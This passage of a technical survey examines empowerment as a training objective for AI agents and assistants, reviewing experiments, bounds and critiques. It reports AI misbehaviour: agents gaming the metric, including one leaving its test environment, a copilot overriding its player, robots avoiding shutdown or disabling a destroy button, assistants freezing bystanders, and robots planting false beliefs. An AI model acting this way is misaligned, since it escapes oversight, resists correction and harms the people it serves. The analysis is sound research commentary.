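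The gap is statistically solid, but the negative values show that the estimate is imprecise. True mutual information is never below zero, so the estimate is off by around a tenth of a bit in a setting where a valid password scores only 0.15. A monitor of this kind would also share the weakness that Amodei and colleagues found in the penalty, since a login that opens many harmless pages can score higher than one that exposes a single dangerous switch.

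Song and colleagues call EELMA a promising training objective for language model agents, but warn that optimising empowerment can encourage gaming of the metric and unsafe exploration. Their data suggest that an agent trained to raise the EELMA estimate could game it by leaving its test environment, as Qwen did, or by provoking as many different error messages as possible.

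## Assistants trained to raise a person's empowerment

A designer can also reward an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. The channel runs from the person's actions to future states, and the assistant counts as part of the person's surroundings. The assistant earns reward by opening a door, clearing an obstacle or getting out of the way, since each increases how much the person's actions can achieve.

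These assistants are attractive mainly because they don't need to know what the person wants. Most assistance methods infer a goal or reward from the person's behaviour. This requires a set of candidate goals and an assumption about how goals lead to actions, often that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. If the real goal isn't among the candidates, or the person doesn't behave as assumed, the assistant may help with the wrong thing. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person is heading for door C, but the robot infers B and opens only that. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

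Even when a robot correctly guesses a person's goal, it may be unclear how much the robot should do. If heavy objects block a hallway, it could clear a path or pick the person up and carry them to the other end. Du and colleagues prefer clearing the path, because the person still decides where to go.

### Replacing Asimov's laws

Salge and Polani (2017) proposed an early version of this idea in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must keep humans from harm, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Real robots can't follow such laws, partly because even lawyers disagree about what "harm" means. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel capacity.

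| Law | The channel runs from | to |
|---|---|---|
| Protect humans | the person's actions | the person's sensors |
| Obey humans | the person's actions | the robot's sensors |
| Protect yourself | the robot's actions | the robot's sensors |

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it will shield the person without needing a rule about lasers. It will also avoid standing right next to the person, where it would be in the way.

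Salge and Polani point out that the stand-in for obedience only requires the robot to respond consistently to the person's actions, not in any particular way. Because the measure is invariant to relabelling, a robot that goes left whenever the person waves right scores as well as one that goes right. Salge and Polani expect people to learn the robot's code and use it to give commands, but the measure doesn't favor codes that are easy to learn.

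The three capacities can also conflict. In another simulation, the robot shuts down whenever the person comes within a certain distance. Near that distance, the capacity from the person to the robot rises, because the person can stop the robot by stepping closer. The robot's own empowerment falls there for the same reason, so a robot that gives most weight to its own empowerment will keep away from anyone who can switch it off. Strictly putting the person's empowerment first wouldn't work well either, since the robot could nearly always find some tiny gain in it and would never get to the other two capacities. Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would make the other two unnecessary, because a robot that works and obeys adds to what its owner can do later. They didn't test this, and their simulations involved no real people.

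This approach uses a model of the person's abilities instead of a model of their goals. The robot has to recognise the person and know which actions they can take and what they can perceive. If the modelled sensors register only the person's position, the robot will protect their freedom to move and nothing else. A restriction that benefits people years later, such as an environmental law, counts only as a loss if empowerment is calculated over a few steps.

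### The spread of final positions

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

With the person boxed in at the centre of the grid, goal inference succeeded in all 100 trials when one of two candidate goals was right. It took 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 for empowerment, which also always succeeded. But goal inference succeeded only 50% of the time when every cell was a candidate, and 55% when neither of two candidates was right. In the failures, the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence,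 so it never corrected the mistake. A real person would probably have pointed or complained, so these trials may overstate how often goal inference fails. Du and colleagues recommend inference when the set of goals is small and correct.

Du and colleagues needed a faster method for their second experiment, because the assistant had to learn while people played. They simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the final positions as a proxy for empowerment. This proxy can rank states wrongly. Two equally likely landing spots ten metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres, while ten equally likely spots in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of only 8.25. Yet the ten spots offer 3.3 bits of empowerment and the two spots only 1. Random gusts would also raise the variance, although they reduce empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy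 assumes the noise is weak and the same everywhere.

The task was Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A copilot could override the player's inputs. It had access to the lander's motion and the player's last twenty inputs, but not the location of the flags. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, one trained with the variance bonus and one without. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher for control over the lander, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions. Players commented that it steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control.

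This is good evidence that the bonus helped real people, but it doesn't show that empowerment would work as the only reward. Both copilots also earned reward for landing between the flags, and the bonus had a weight of just 0.001. When Du and colleagues raised the weight too far, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, as one would expect, since landing ends the lander's options.

### Counting another agent's choices

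*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a helper that tries to give another agent more choice. The paper measures choice in three ways: the number of states the other agent can reach within a fixed number of steps, the entropy of its future state, and the entropy of its next action. These measures leave out the link between actions and outcomes.

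Counting reachable states is equivalent to measuring empowerment when every action has one certain outcome, but otherwise the two measures can differ. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state can remain reachable entirely because of other agents or outside forces, in which case the agent's own actions don't influence it. The entropy of the agent's next action has a different weakness, because an indecisive agent scores well on it.

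Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helpers only with simulated agents, on grids with doors and dead ends, in a foraging game and in a game of tag. Helpers trained only to increase the other agent's choices did about as well as a helper trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better. However, a helper could also block the other agent's path. The measure can encourage this because an agent that enters a dead end has fewer places to go next. A helper scored on the number of places the agent can reach can therefore score higher by keeping the agent out, even if its goal is at the far end.

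### Learning from the person's actual behaviour

Counting states and simulating continuations both become impractical when a state is an image. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate effective empowerment from recorded interaction instead. They train a pair of InfoNCE scorers, as EELMA later did, one with the person's action and one without it. The difference between the scores estimates how much that action mattered:

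log { p(future state | state, person's action) / p(future state | state) }.

This difference is the assistant's reward at each step. Training maximises the sum of these rewards over time, so the assistant should also help the person reach situations where their actions will matter later.

Computing the reward from the person's actual behaviour keeps the assistant from protecting options that the person never uses. However, the assistant gets no reward for giving new options to somebody who always does the same thing. Options can affect the reward only when the person's behaviour varies, whether because they have different goals at different times or because they make mistakes.

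Myers and colleagues also proved the link to reward that Song and colleagues later adapted:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions. The proof also needs a long horizon. Goals, which the method was supposed to do without, come back here as the assumption that rewards are spread evenly over states. The guarantee also covers only the average over all those goals. For one person who wants one particular thing, it promises nothing.

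In their first experiment, Myers and colleagues used the grid with blocks. With two blocks, their assistant eventually did as well as one trained on the variance proxy, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks it did much better, and the variance proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The second experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game in which one cook was a program trained by imitation and the other was the assistant. The scores were:

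| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment outperformed the random assistant by between 21% and 40%. Reward inference was a weak baseline, since it did about as well as random behaviour in two kitchens and far worse in the third. We therefore can't tell from these results how empowerment would compare with goal inference that works.

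The reward encourages the assistant to follow the other cook's lead, as its behaviour in Coordination Ring shows. Although one pot was nearly full and its dish was closer to being finished, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion into an empty pot, then added one of its own to the same pot.

Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people, which they list among its limitations. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, and it might game its reward by restricting its own observations. They add that empowerment can conflict with what a person wants. For example, a family may want a child even though having one rules out many holiday options. Somebody could also reverse the sign of the reward to train an assistant that disempowers its target. In newer simulated tests, Yang and colleagues trained assistants to raise one user's empowerment and found that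 a bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code completion. Coding assistants often begin a suggestion well and then guess wrong about what the programmer intends. The programmer accepts the whole block and then has to repair part of it. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the routine parts and returns control to the programmer when there is a decision to make.

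Empower starts with a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model reads the text before the cut and assigns a probability to each token that follows. Starting at the cut, the method takes the longest stretch of tokens whose combined probability stays above a threshold, 2^(−η), and trains the assistant to write that stretch and stop. For example, if η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three have a combined probability of 0.91, but the fourth would lower it to 0.55, so the assistant learns to write three tokens. The language model isn't given the problem that the program is meant to solve, so a stretch qualifies only if the code so far makes it predictable.

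Nobody has to rate suggestions, and the assistant doesn't interact with a person during training. It also never earns reward for raising an estimate of empowerment, which removes the most direct way to game that estimate.

The connection with empowerment is an upper bound. Let N be the programmer's next token, F the future text and T the text so far. Then

I(N;F|T) = H(N|T) − H(N|F,T) ≤ H(N|T).

If the next token is nearly certain, it can carry almost no information about the future, so the programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a token can be hard to predict and still have no effect on the later code, as when a programmer is equally likely to begin a comment with "The" or "This", which is 1 bit of entropy. The bound therefore justifies having the assistant write predictable text, but it shows only that the assistant stops where the choice is hard to predict,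 not that the choice matters there.

A stricter reading of the definition makes this worse. Ellis and colleagues set the horizon to a single step, and the text one step later includes the token the programmer has just typed. H(N|F,T) is therefore zero and the bound becomes an equality. Empowerment then measures only how unpredictable the token is, so the first word of a comment can count for as much as the choice between two algorithms.

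The entropy estimate is also rough, because it uses only the token that the author wrote. If that token had a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 0.15 bits, while the true entropy is at least 0.47. With an accurate language model, the errors average out over many programs, but any single estimate can be low even where the author had a real choice.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

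In the main simulation, a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer. It had also written the training programs by attempting each of 4,138 competition problems once, and incorrect attempts were included. In the test, it worked through 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting each of the assistant's suggestions and then writing up to ten tokens itself. Ellis and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. The table gives the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best competing version of the same assistant.

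| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are between one and two points, so five of the six differences are convincing. The alternatives included untrained assistants and others trained on the same programs but with a fixed number of tokens per suggestion. The fixed-length versions are the most useful comparison, because they differ from Empower only in where they learned to stop. On average, Empower solved about twice as many problems as the version trained to suggest 20 tokens. The abstract gives the increase as 192%, but the full results show one nearer 100%. The results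 don't include a programmer working alone, so they don't show whether any of these assistants was better than having no assistant.

With Llama as the programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had the highest acceptance rates (54% to 60%, against 32% to 49% for Empower) but led to fewer correct programs. Ellis and colleagues therefore introduced a score that counts only correct programs and falls with every token the programmer has to read or write. A correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer read 1,000 tokens and wrote 200. Empower also scored highest on this measure in all six comparisons.

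Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two short Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other, the baseline, was the same model untrained and limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the baseline's, and later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.9 with the baseline.

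Empower also made fewer suggestions than the baseline, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People therefore accepted roughly 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the baseline. The difference in deletions may come from length alone. If accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the baseline. The study measured preference, acceptance and deletion, but not whether people finished sooner or wrote better programs.

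The user study also used a much more generous threshold than the simulation. Ellis and colleagues chose η = 4 after a pilot study. This setting accepts any stretch of tokens with a combined probability above 6%, so the assistant could write well past the first uncertain token. The participants clearly liked an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. It is harder to say whether they liked it because it stopped at decisions, since the study didn't include an equally brief assistant that stopped at random.

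## What a person's empowerment leaves out

More influence over the future doesn't necessarily get people more of what they want, though designers who reward an assistant for a person's influence hope it will. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that people need influence to reliably achieve their goals, but can have a great deal of it and still be unable to achieve any of them.

In their setting, a person and a robot interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states. The person has one of N equally likely goals, and the robot doesn't know which. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory, or how much somebody who watched the whole interaction would learn about what the person was after. The main result is a chain of bounds:

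floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment.

The first inequality sets a minimum for goal revelation based on how often the person succeeds. If no trajectory can satisfy two goals at once, a watcher can guess the goal by seeing which one the person achieved, and will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the minimum information needed to guess that well. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the remaining uncertainty about the goal is at most h(e) + e log(N − 1), where N is the number of goals and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The first term covers whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers which other goal is correct if it is. With four goals and a 90% success rate, goal revelation is therefore at least 2 − 0.47 − 0.16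 = 1.37 bits. This minimum rises from 0 bits at a 25% success rate to 2 bits when the person always succeeds.

The second inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the actions transmit. This resembles the data-processing inequality, but people also react to events. When somebody opens an umbrella because it's raining, there is mutual information between their actions and the weather, even though they don't influence the weather. To exclude such cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use James Massey's directed information, which counts at each step only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next state from the earlier states. The amount by which directed information exceeds goal revelation measures influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of exploration, hesitation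 or mistakes.

The last inequality holds because empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and the person's actual behaviour is one of the candidates. The third quantity in the chain is therefore a version of effective empowerment, computed over the whole trajectory.

### A board of useless switches

None of these inequalities holds in reverse. Suppose there are four rooms and a board with seven switches, and a person has three steps to enter the room they want. The robot can either open the rooms and freeze the switches, or lock the rooms and leave the switches working.

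| | Switches work, rooms locked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Possible trajectories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the right room | 0% | 100% |

If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories. If the rooms are open, they can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps and stay there, or wait throughout, which gives 13. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore lock the rooms. It would do the same with only five switches, and the gap between the two counts grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

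Klyubin and colleagues originally counted final states instead of whole trajectories, but the switches still score higher under that measure. After three steps, the switches can be in 64 settings (6 bits), while the open rooms allow five final positions (2.32 bits). The example is artificial, but most environments offer far more ways to act than people have reasons to act. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean, not about the position of each dust particle.

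Effective empowerment gives the right answer here as long as the person keeps trying the locked doors. Their actions then have no effect, so effective empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 2 bits when the rooms are open. But if they get bored and flip switches at random, it can reach 9 bits. They could also use the switches to signal which room they want, which would raise goal revelation to its maximum of 2 bits even though the door would still be locked.

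### A swapped interface

Effective empowerment does no better than empowerment when an interface delivers the wrong thing. For example, suppose a person wants tea half the time and coffee the other half, and a machine serves the right drink in 90% of cases and nothing in the rest. A served drink fully reveals the person's goal, while getting nothing reveals no information about it, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

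Now swap the wiring, so that every request for tea produces coffee and the other way round. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because each drink identifies the request as well as it did before. Empowerment and effective empowerment don't change either, since mutual information ignores relabelling. The success rate, however, falls from 90% to zero. Of the four quantities in the chain, only the floor registers this, dropping from 0.53 bits to 0. (It starts below 0.9 because it uses only the success rate and allows for the worst case, in which every failure produces the other drink.)

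A real customer would soon learn to ask for tea when they wanted coffee, but the proof assumes that the person keeps pursuing each goal in the same way. In practice, the swap does lasting harm only if the person can't discover it or can't work around it. Lasting harm is more likely when a choice comes up only once, when its results appear much later, or when the assistant keeps changing which request leads to which result.

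### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed both examples to make the measures differ. To test less contrived cases, they generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with random probabilities, and took the best action for whichever outcome they wanted. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27.

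The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments. The state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Most disagreements were mild. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

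These figures come from a simulation with neither fault, since every outcome is something the person might want and nothing is swapped. Even under these favourable conditions, the rankings diverged further as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring how often users get what they were pursuing and how often an interaction would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. These two rates give a lower bound on goal revelation, even when goals overlap. A success rate of 80% and a chance rate of 25% give a bound of 0.96 bits. But a success rate of 0% with the same chance rate gives 0.42 bits, because consistently missing a goal also reveals something about it. Whoever runs the monitor must therefore check whether users are doing better or worse than chance, and the success rate alone is nearly enough to tell. Monitoring also requires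 a record of what each user wanted, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Scrambled keyboards and a light switch

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had encountered the relabelling problem in a practical setting. They wanted to train interfaces for people who control machines with signals such as eye movements or hand gestures, when nobody knows in advance what each signal should mean. An obvious objective is I(X;S′|S), the information that the user's command X carries about the next state S′ when the current state S is known. Scrambling the keys on a keyboard wouldn't lower this quantity, because each key would still produce its own character.

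They fixed this by adding the mutual information between the state and the command, I(S;X) = H(X) − H(X|S). This assumes that people send less noisy commands through a more intuitive interface. Somebody who understands the interface knows what to do in each situation, so H(X|S) is low, while a confused person tries things at random. H(X) also has to stay high, because otherwise an interface could score well by frustrating people until they always sent the same command.

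The assumption is plausible, but the combined objective doesn't use it in the way the argument suggests:

[H(X) − H(X|S)] + [H(X|S) − H(X|S,S′)] = H(X) − H(X|S,S′).

The penalty on noisy commands, H(X|S), cancels out. Suppose two people use a keyboard with four scrambled keys to copy a text made up of four equally common letters. The text is part of the state. One person always presses the right key, and the other finds the layout so confusing that they press keys at random.

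| Typist | State to command | Command to next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Random | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Noise lowers the total only when the change in state doesn't show which command the person sent. On a keyboard it always does.

An online discussion of the method raised the same problem. A critic imagined a screen asking whether the light should be on (1) or off (0). The person types 1, and the machine places a coin heads up. The person's bit has reached the environment, but the light hasn't changed. The critic was responding to a summary by a defender of the method, who showed the objection to a third person. He agreed that the objective as summarised had the problem, but said the summary had left out the term for information from the state to the command, which is meant to make the mapping intuitive. However, the coin reveals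 what the person typed just as well as the light would have. H(X|S,S′) is zero in both cases, so the two machines get the same score for the same pattern of typing. Including the omitted term could work only if the useless coin changed how the person typed, and random typing wouldn't lower the score.

Nevertheless, the score did well in experiments. Twelve people steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction the interface rotated by an unknown angle. After every ten rounds, the method estimated the mutual information and chose a new angle, up to 30 times. People reached the targets much more directly with the chosen angles than with random ones, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance. The correlation may have been high because people struggling with an awkward angle often got stuck at the edge of the screen, where many commands have the same effect.

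The method tended to settle on a rotation of either 0 or 180 degrees. Rotating by 180 degrees inverts the mouse, but people can learn to use it that way. One participant coped by imagining the opposite of the normal movement, and another found angles near 0 and 180 degrees easier than those near 90. The score was apparently higher for interfaces that people could master, but it was no higher for the one that moved the cursor where they pointed than for the inverted one.

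The choice of horizon also mattered. In recordings of people playing Lunar Lander, interfaces that worked better had lower scores one step ahead, because the software prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. They had higher scores when the effect was measured at the end of the round. Reddy and colleagues therefore acknowledge that a designer needs to know in advance when users want their commands to take effect.

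### Costs to a bystander

An assistant can also increase its user's influence while reducing someone else's. Yang and colleagues call a bystander disempowered if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

The theorem concerns actions that raise the user's long-run empowerment but lower the bystander's. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the random one, by a total of η, and the bystander loses at least δ from each. If the bystander gains at most ε from everything else the assistant does differently, the bystander loses overall whenever ηδ > ε. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, but it shows that the harm depends on what the assistant does as well as on the layout of the environment.

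The experiments used a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander walked to goals, which reappeared somewhere else when reached. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities and trained assistants with two different objectives. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
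|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The overall range of 27% to 96% covers two kinds of assistant, and the one that infers goals has the highest figures. The objective made no significant difference for the two assistants that could move only adjacent boxes, but it made a large difference for the other two.

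In the layouts where Yang and colleagues found the worst losses, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, those that inferred goals froze it repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suspect they did this because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's predicted path. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, which may be why freezing was less attractive under that objective.

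The empowerment column is weaker evidence than it looks. The definition counts any drop, however small, so an assistant whose effect on bystanders was pure noise would seem to harm them in about half of the layouts. None of the four figures is clearly above half. The definition also uses everybody's actual behaviour, but the estimation procedure has everyone, including the assistant, move at random, so it can detect a blocked path but not an assistant that is about to block one.

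The evidence is much stronger in a separate set of 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before entering a goal. The assistant trained on the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. Yang and colleagues then trained a second assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander had more empowerment with this assistant than with the first in 52% of the 106 layouts, and there was no significant difference in the others, but the user earned significantly less reward. Adding up empowerment also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and somebody has to decide how much each person counts.

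### Whether people want empowerment itself

Jacob Cannell makes a more ambitious case for empowerment. He argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". In his view, evolution gave people drives towards things that help with almost any distant aim, such as knowledge, wealth, status and even fun, because it couldn't make them plan directly for descendants decades away. People's final goals differ and change over time, but the best plans for achieving them begin with much the same steps. An AI that maximises people's empowerment would take those steps without having to know each person's final goals.

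Critics replied that this confuses why a desire evolved with what people desire. Curiosity and fun may have evolved because they made people more capable, but people want fun for its own sake. If an AI treated fun only as a means to power, its goals for people would differ from their own. One critic predicted that such an AI would oppose people using up their power on anything, and would favor persuading or altering them to want power as an end in itself.

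Others pointed out that people sometimes choose fewer options, as when they take a submarine trip or tie themselves to a tree in protest. One of them cited the copilot in Du and colleagues' experiment, which hovered instead of landing when the empowerment bonus was too large. The hardest case was a person who wants to die. Cannell answered that any properly aligned AI would try to prevent suicide, so he counted it in favour of empowerment. His critics saw it as a sign that the AI would override other choices too.

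Cannell conceded that somebody who eats an expensive meal alone is giving up later options for present pleasure, and that an AI would have to learn such preferences separately. But he maintained that the conflict fades over longer horizons. For example, a lander that hovers will eventually run out of fuel, so a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. He also argued that the AI would have no reason to change people's long-term goals, because maximising somebody's empowerment is nearly the same as maximising their ability to achieve those goals.

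The switch board is a counterexample to that last claim, at least for empowerment as channel capacity. The person has the most empowerment exactly when they can't achieve any of their goals, and a longer horizon widens the gap between the two. A critic of Cannell's proposal described a similar case, in which a person sits in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions decide everything that happens, but they can't steer the outcome. Cannell is probably right that money, health and knowledge help with most long-term goals, but this is a reason to reward the ability to achieve goals, which channel capacity doesn't measure.

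### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure on this ability. They start with a list of goals that a person might have, each defined as a set of states in which the goal is achieved. For each goal, a model of human behaviour predicts how likely the person would be to achieve it if they tried. This probability, reduced for any delay, is C. The person's power is then

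power = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the listed goals and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. The robot never has to know which goal the person actually has.

If a person can achieve any of k goals for certain, their power is log₂ k, the same as empowerment with k reachable states. The exponent ζ makes reliability count for more. With ζ = 2, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, including that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing and that power from unrelated parts of life adds up.

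The measure detects both of the faults that empowerment misses. Swapping the drinks machine reduces C from 0.9 to 0 for tea and for coffee, and locking the rooms reduces it to 0 for every room. (The logarithm would then be minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring every state to belong to at least one listed goal, so that a person has always achieved something.)

The measure also accounts for human error. A robot that maximises empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but too many options make mistakes more likely. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. This is about 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. In another example, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation once before carrying out an order.

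When several people are involved, the formula for combining their power gives the most weight to the people with the least power. At one setting, one person's fall from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain for two others who start at 1 bit. A bystander would therefore be well protected, as long as the robot includes them in the calculation.

Heitzig and Potham's analysis also predicts some less welcome behaviour. The robot usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, since a destroyed robot can never help anybody again. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if these helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's combined power. That defence depends on the measure of power being right, and there is still little evidence that it is. The 2026 paper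 analyses small theoretical examples. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a learning experiment in a gridworld and called for tests with real people.

### Which goals to count

The quality of the measure depends on its list of goals. Suppose the robot with the switch board lists every setting of the switches as a possible goal, along with the four rooms. If it locks the rooms, the person can reach 64 settings in three steps, which gives 6 bits of power (ignoring delay). If it opens them, the person can reach four rooms and already has the current setting, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The robot will therefore lock the rooms again, and both values are the same as those that empowerment gives for final states.

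Requiring every state to belong to some goal doesn't prevent this. It excludes lists that are too short, but a list padded with goals that nobody has can still meet the requirement. Leaving out the switches would fix the example, but somebody has to know that people care about rooms and not switches. Heitzig and Potham hope to get goals from the general knowledge in large language models, which wouldn't require data about any particular person.

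A robot that can influence the list of goals could also raise its score by adding easy ones, without making anybody better off. Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham also warn of "wishful thinking", in which convenient but inaccurate models of the world, people's behaviour or their possible goals make people appear more powerful than they are.

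They also suggest a compromise in which the robot weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it and updates those weights as it watches the person. Switch settings would soon have almost no weight. But the robot would then be inferring goals again, and it could obstruct a real goal that it had wrongly judged unlikely. Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistant did this when it put a block on top of the person's destination.

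## Skill discovery and the reward for distinguishable behaviour

Heitzig and Potham's robot needs a list of goals that people might have, but skill discovery does not. The agent draws arbitrary labels, learns a different behaviour for each, and leaves people to find uses for them later. This is attractive because a simulated robot can practise using few resources, while every human judgement takes somebody's time. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, suggested that people could then pick from the finished skills instead of guiding the training step by step.

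Their method, DIAYN, repeats a simple loop:

1. Draw a skill label z at random, say a number from 1 to 4.
2. Let the agent act for a whole episode with z as an extra input.
3. Show each state s that the agent visits to a classifier, which doesn't see z and gives each label a probability, q(z|s).
4. Reward the agent for that step with log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of drawing z.
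5. Train the classifier on the true labels and the agent on its rewards, then start again.

With four equally likely labels, the agent earns 0 − log₂(1/4) = 2 bits when the classifier assigns probability 1 to the correct label, and 0 bits when it assigns probability 1/4 to every label. The average reward is the variational bound on I(S;Z), the mutual information between states and skills, computed from the classifier's predictions.

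Although the term log p(z) is a constant, it can give the agent an incentive to survive. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, and an agent that could end the episode early would do so. Including the term keeps the reward from being negative as long as the classifier does at least as well as chance, which Eysenbach and colleagues say encourages the agent "to stay alive".

### Which variables the methods couple

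VIC (Variational Intrinsic Control) preceded DIAYN, and DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills) followed it. All three reward skills for being recognisable, but they use different evidence to recognise them. Suppose a runner using one skill goes clockwise round a circular track, and a runner using another goes anticlockwise. The state records only the runner's position, and both runners finish where they started.

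| Method | The skill label is coupled with | Information from the two runners |
|---|---|---|
| VIC | the final state | 0 bits |
| DIAYN | every state visited, taken singly | 0 bits |
| DADS | the next state, given the current one | 1 bit |

Both runners visit the same positions and end at the same place, so only the direction of each step gives them away.

VIC also learns how often to draw each skill, which changes the objective from mutual information to channel capacity. When Eysenbach and colleagues ran VIC on a simulated two-legged runner, it soon drew only a handful of skills, because the skills that were already distinctive came up more often and so got most of the practice. DIAYN avoids this by keeping all skills equally likely.

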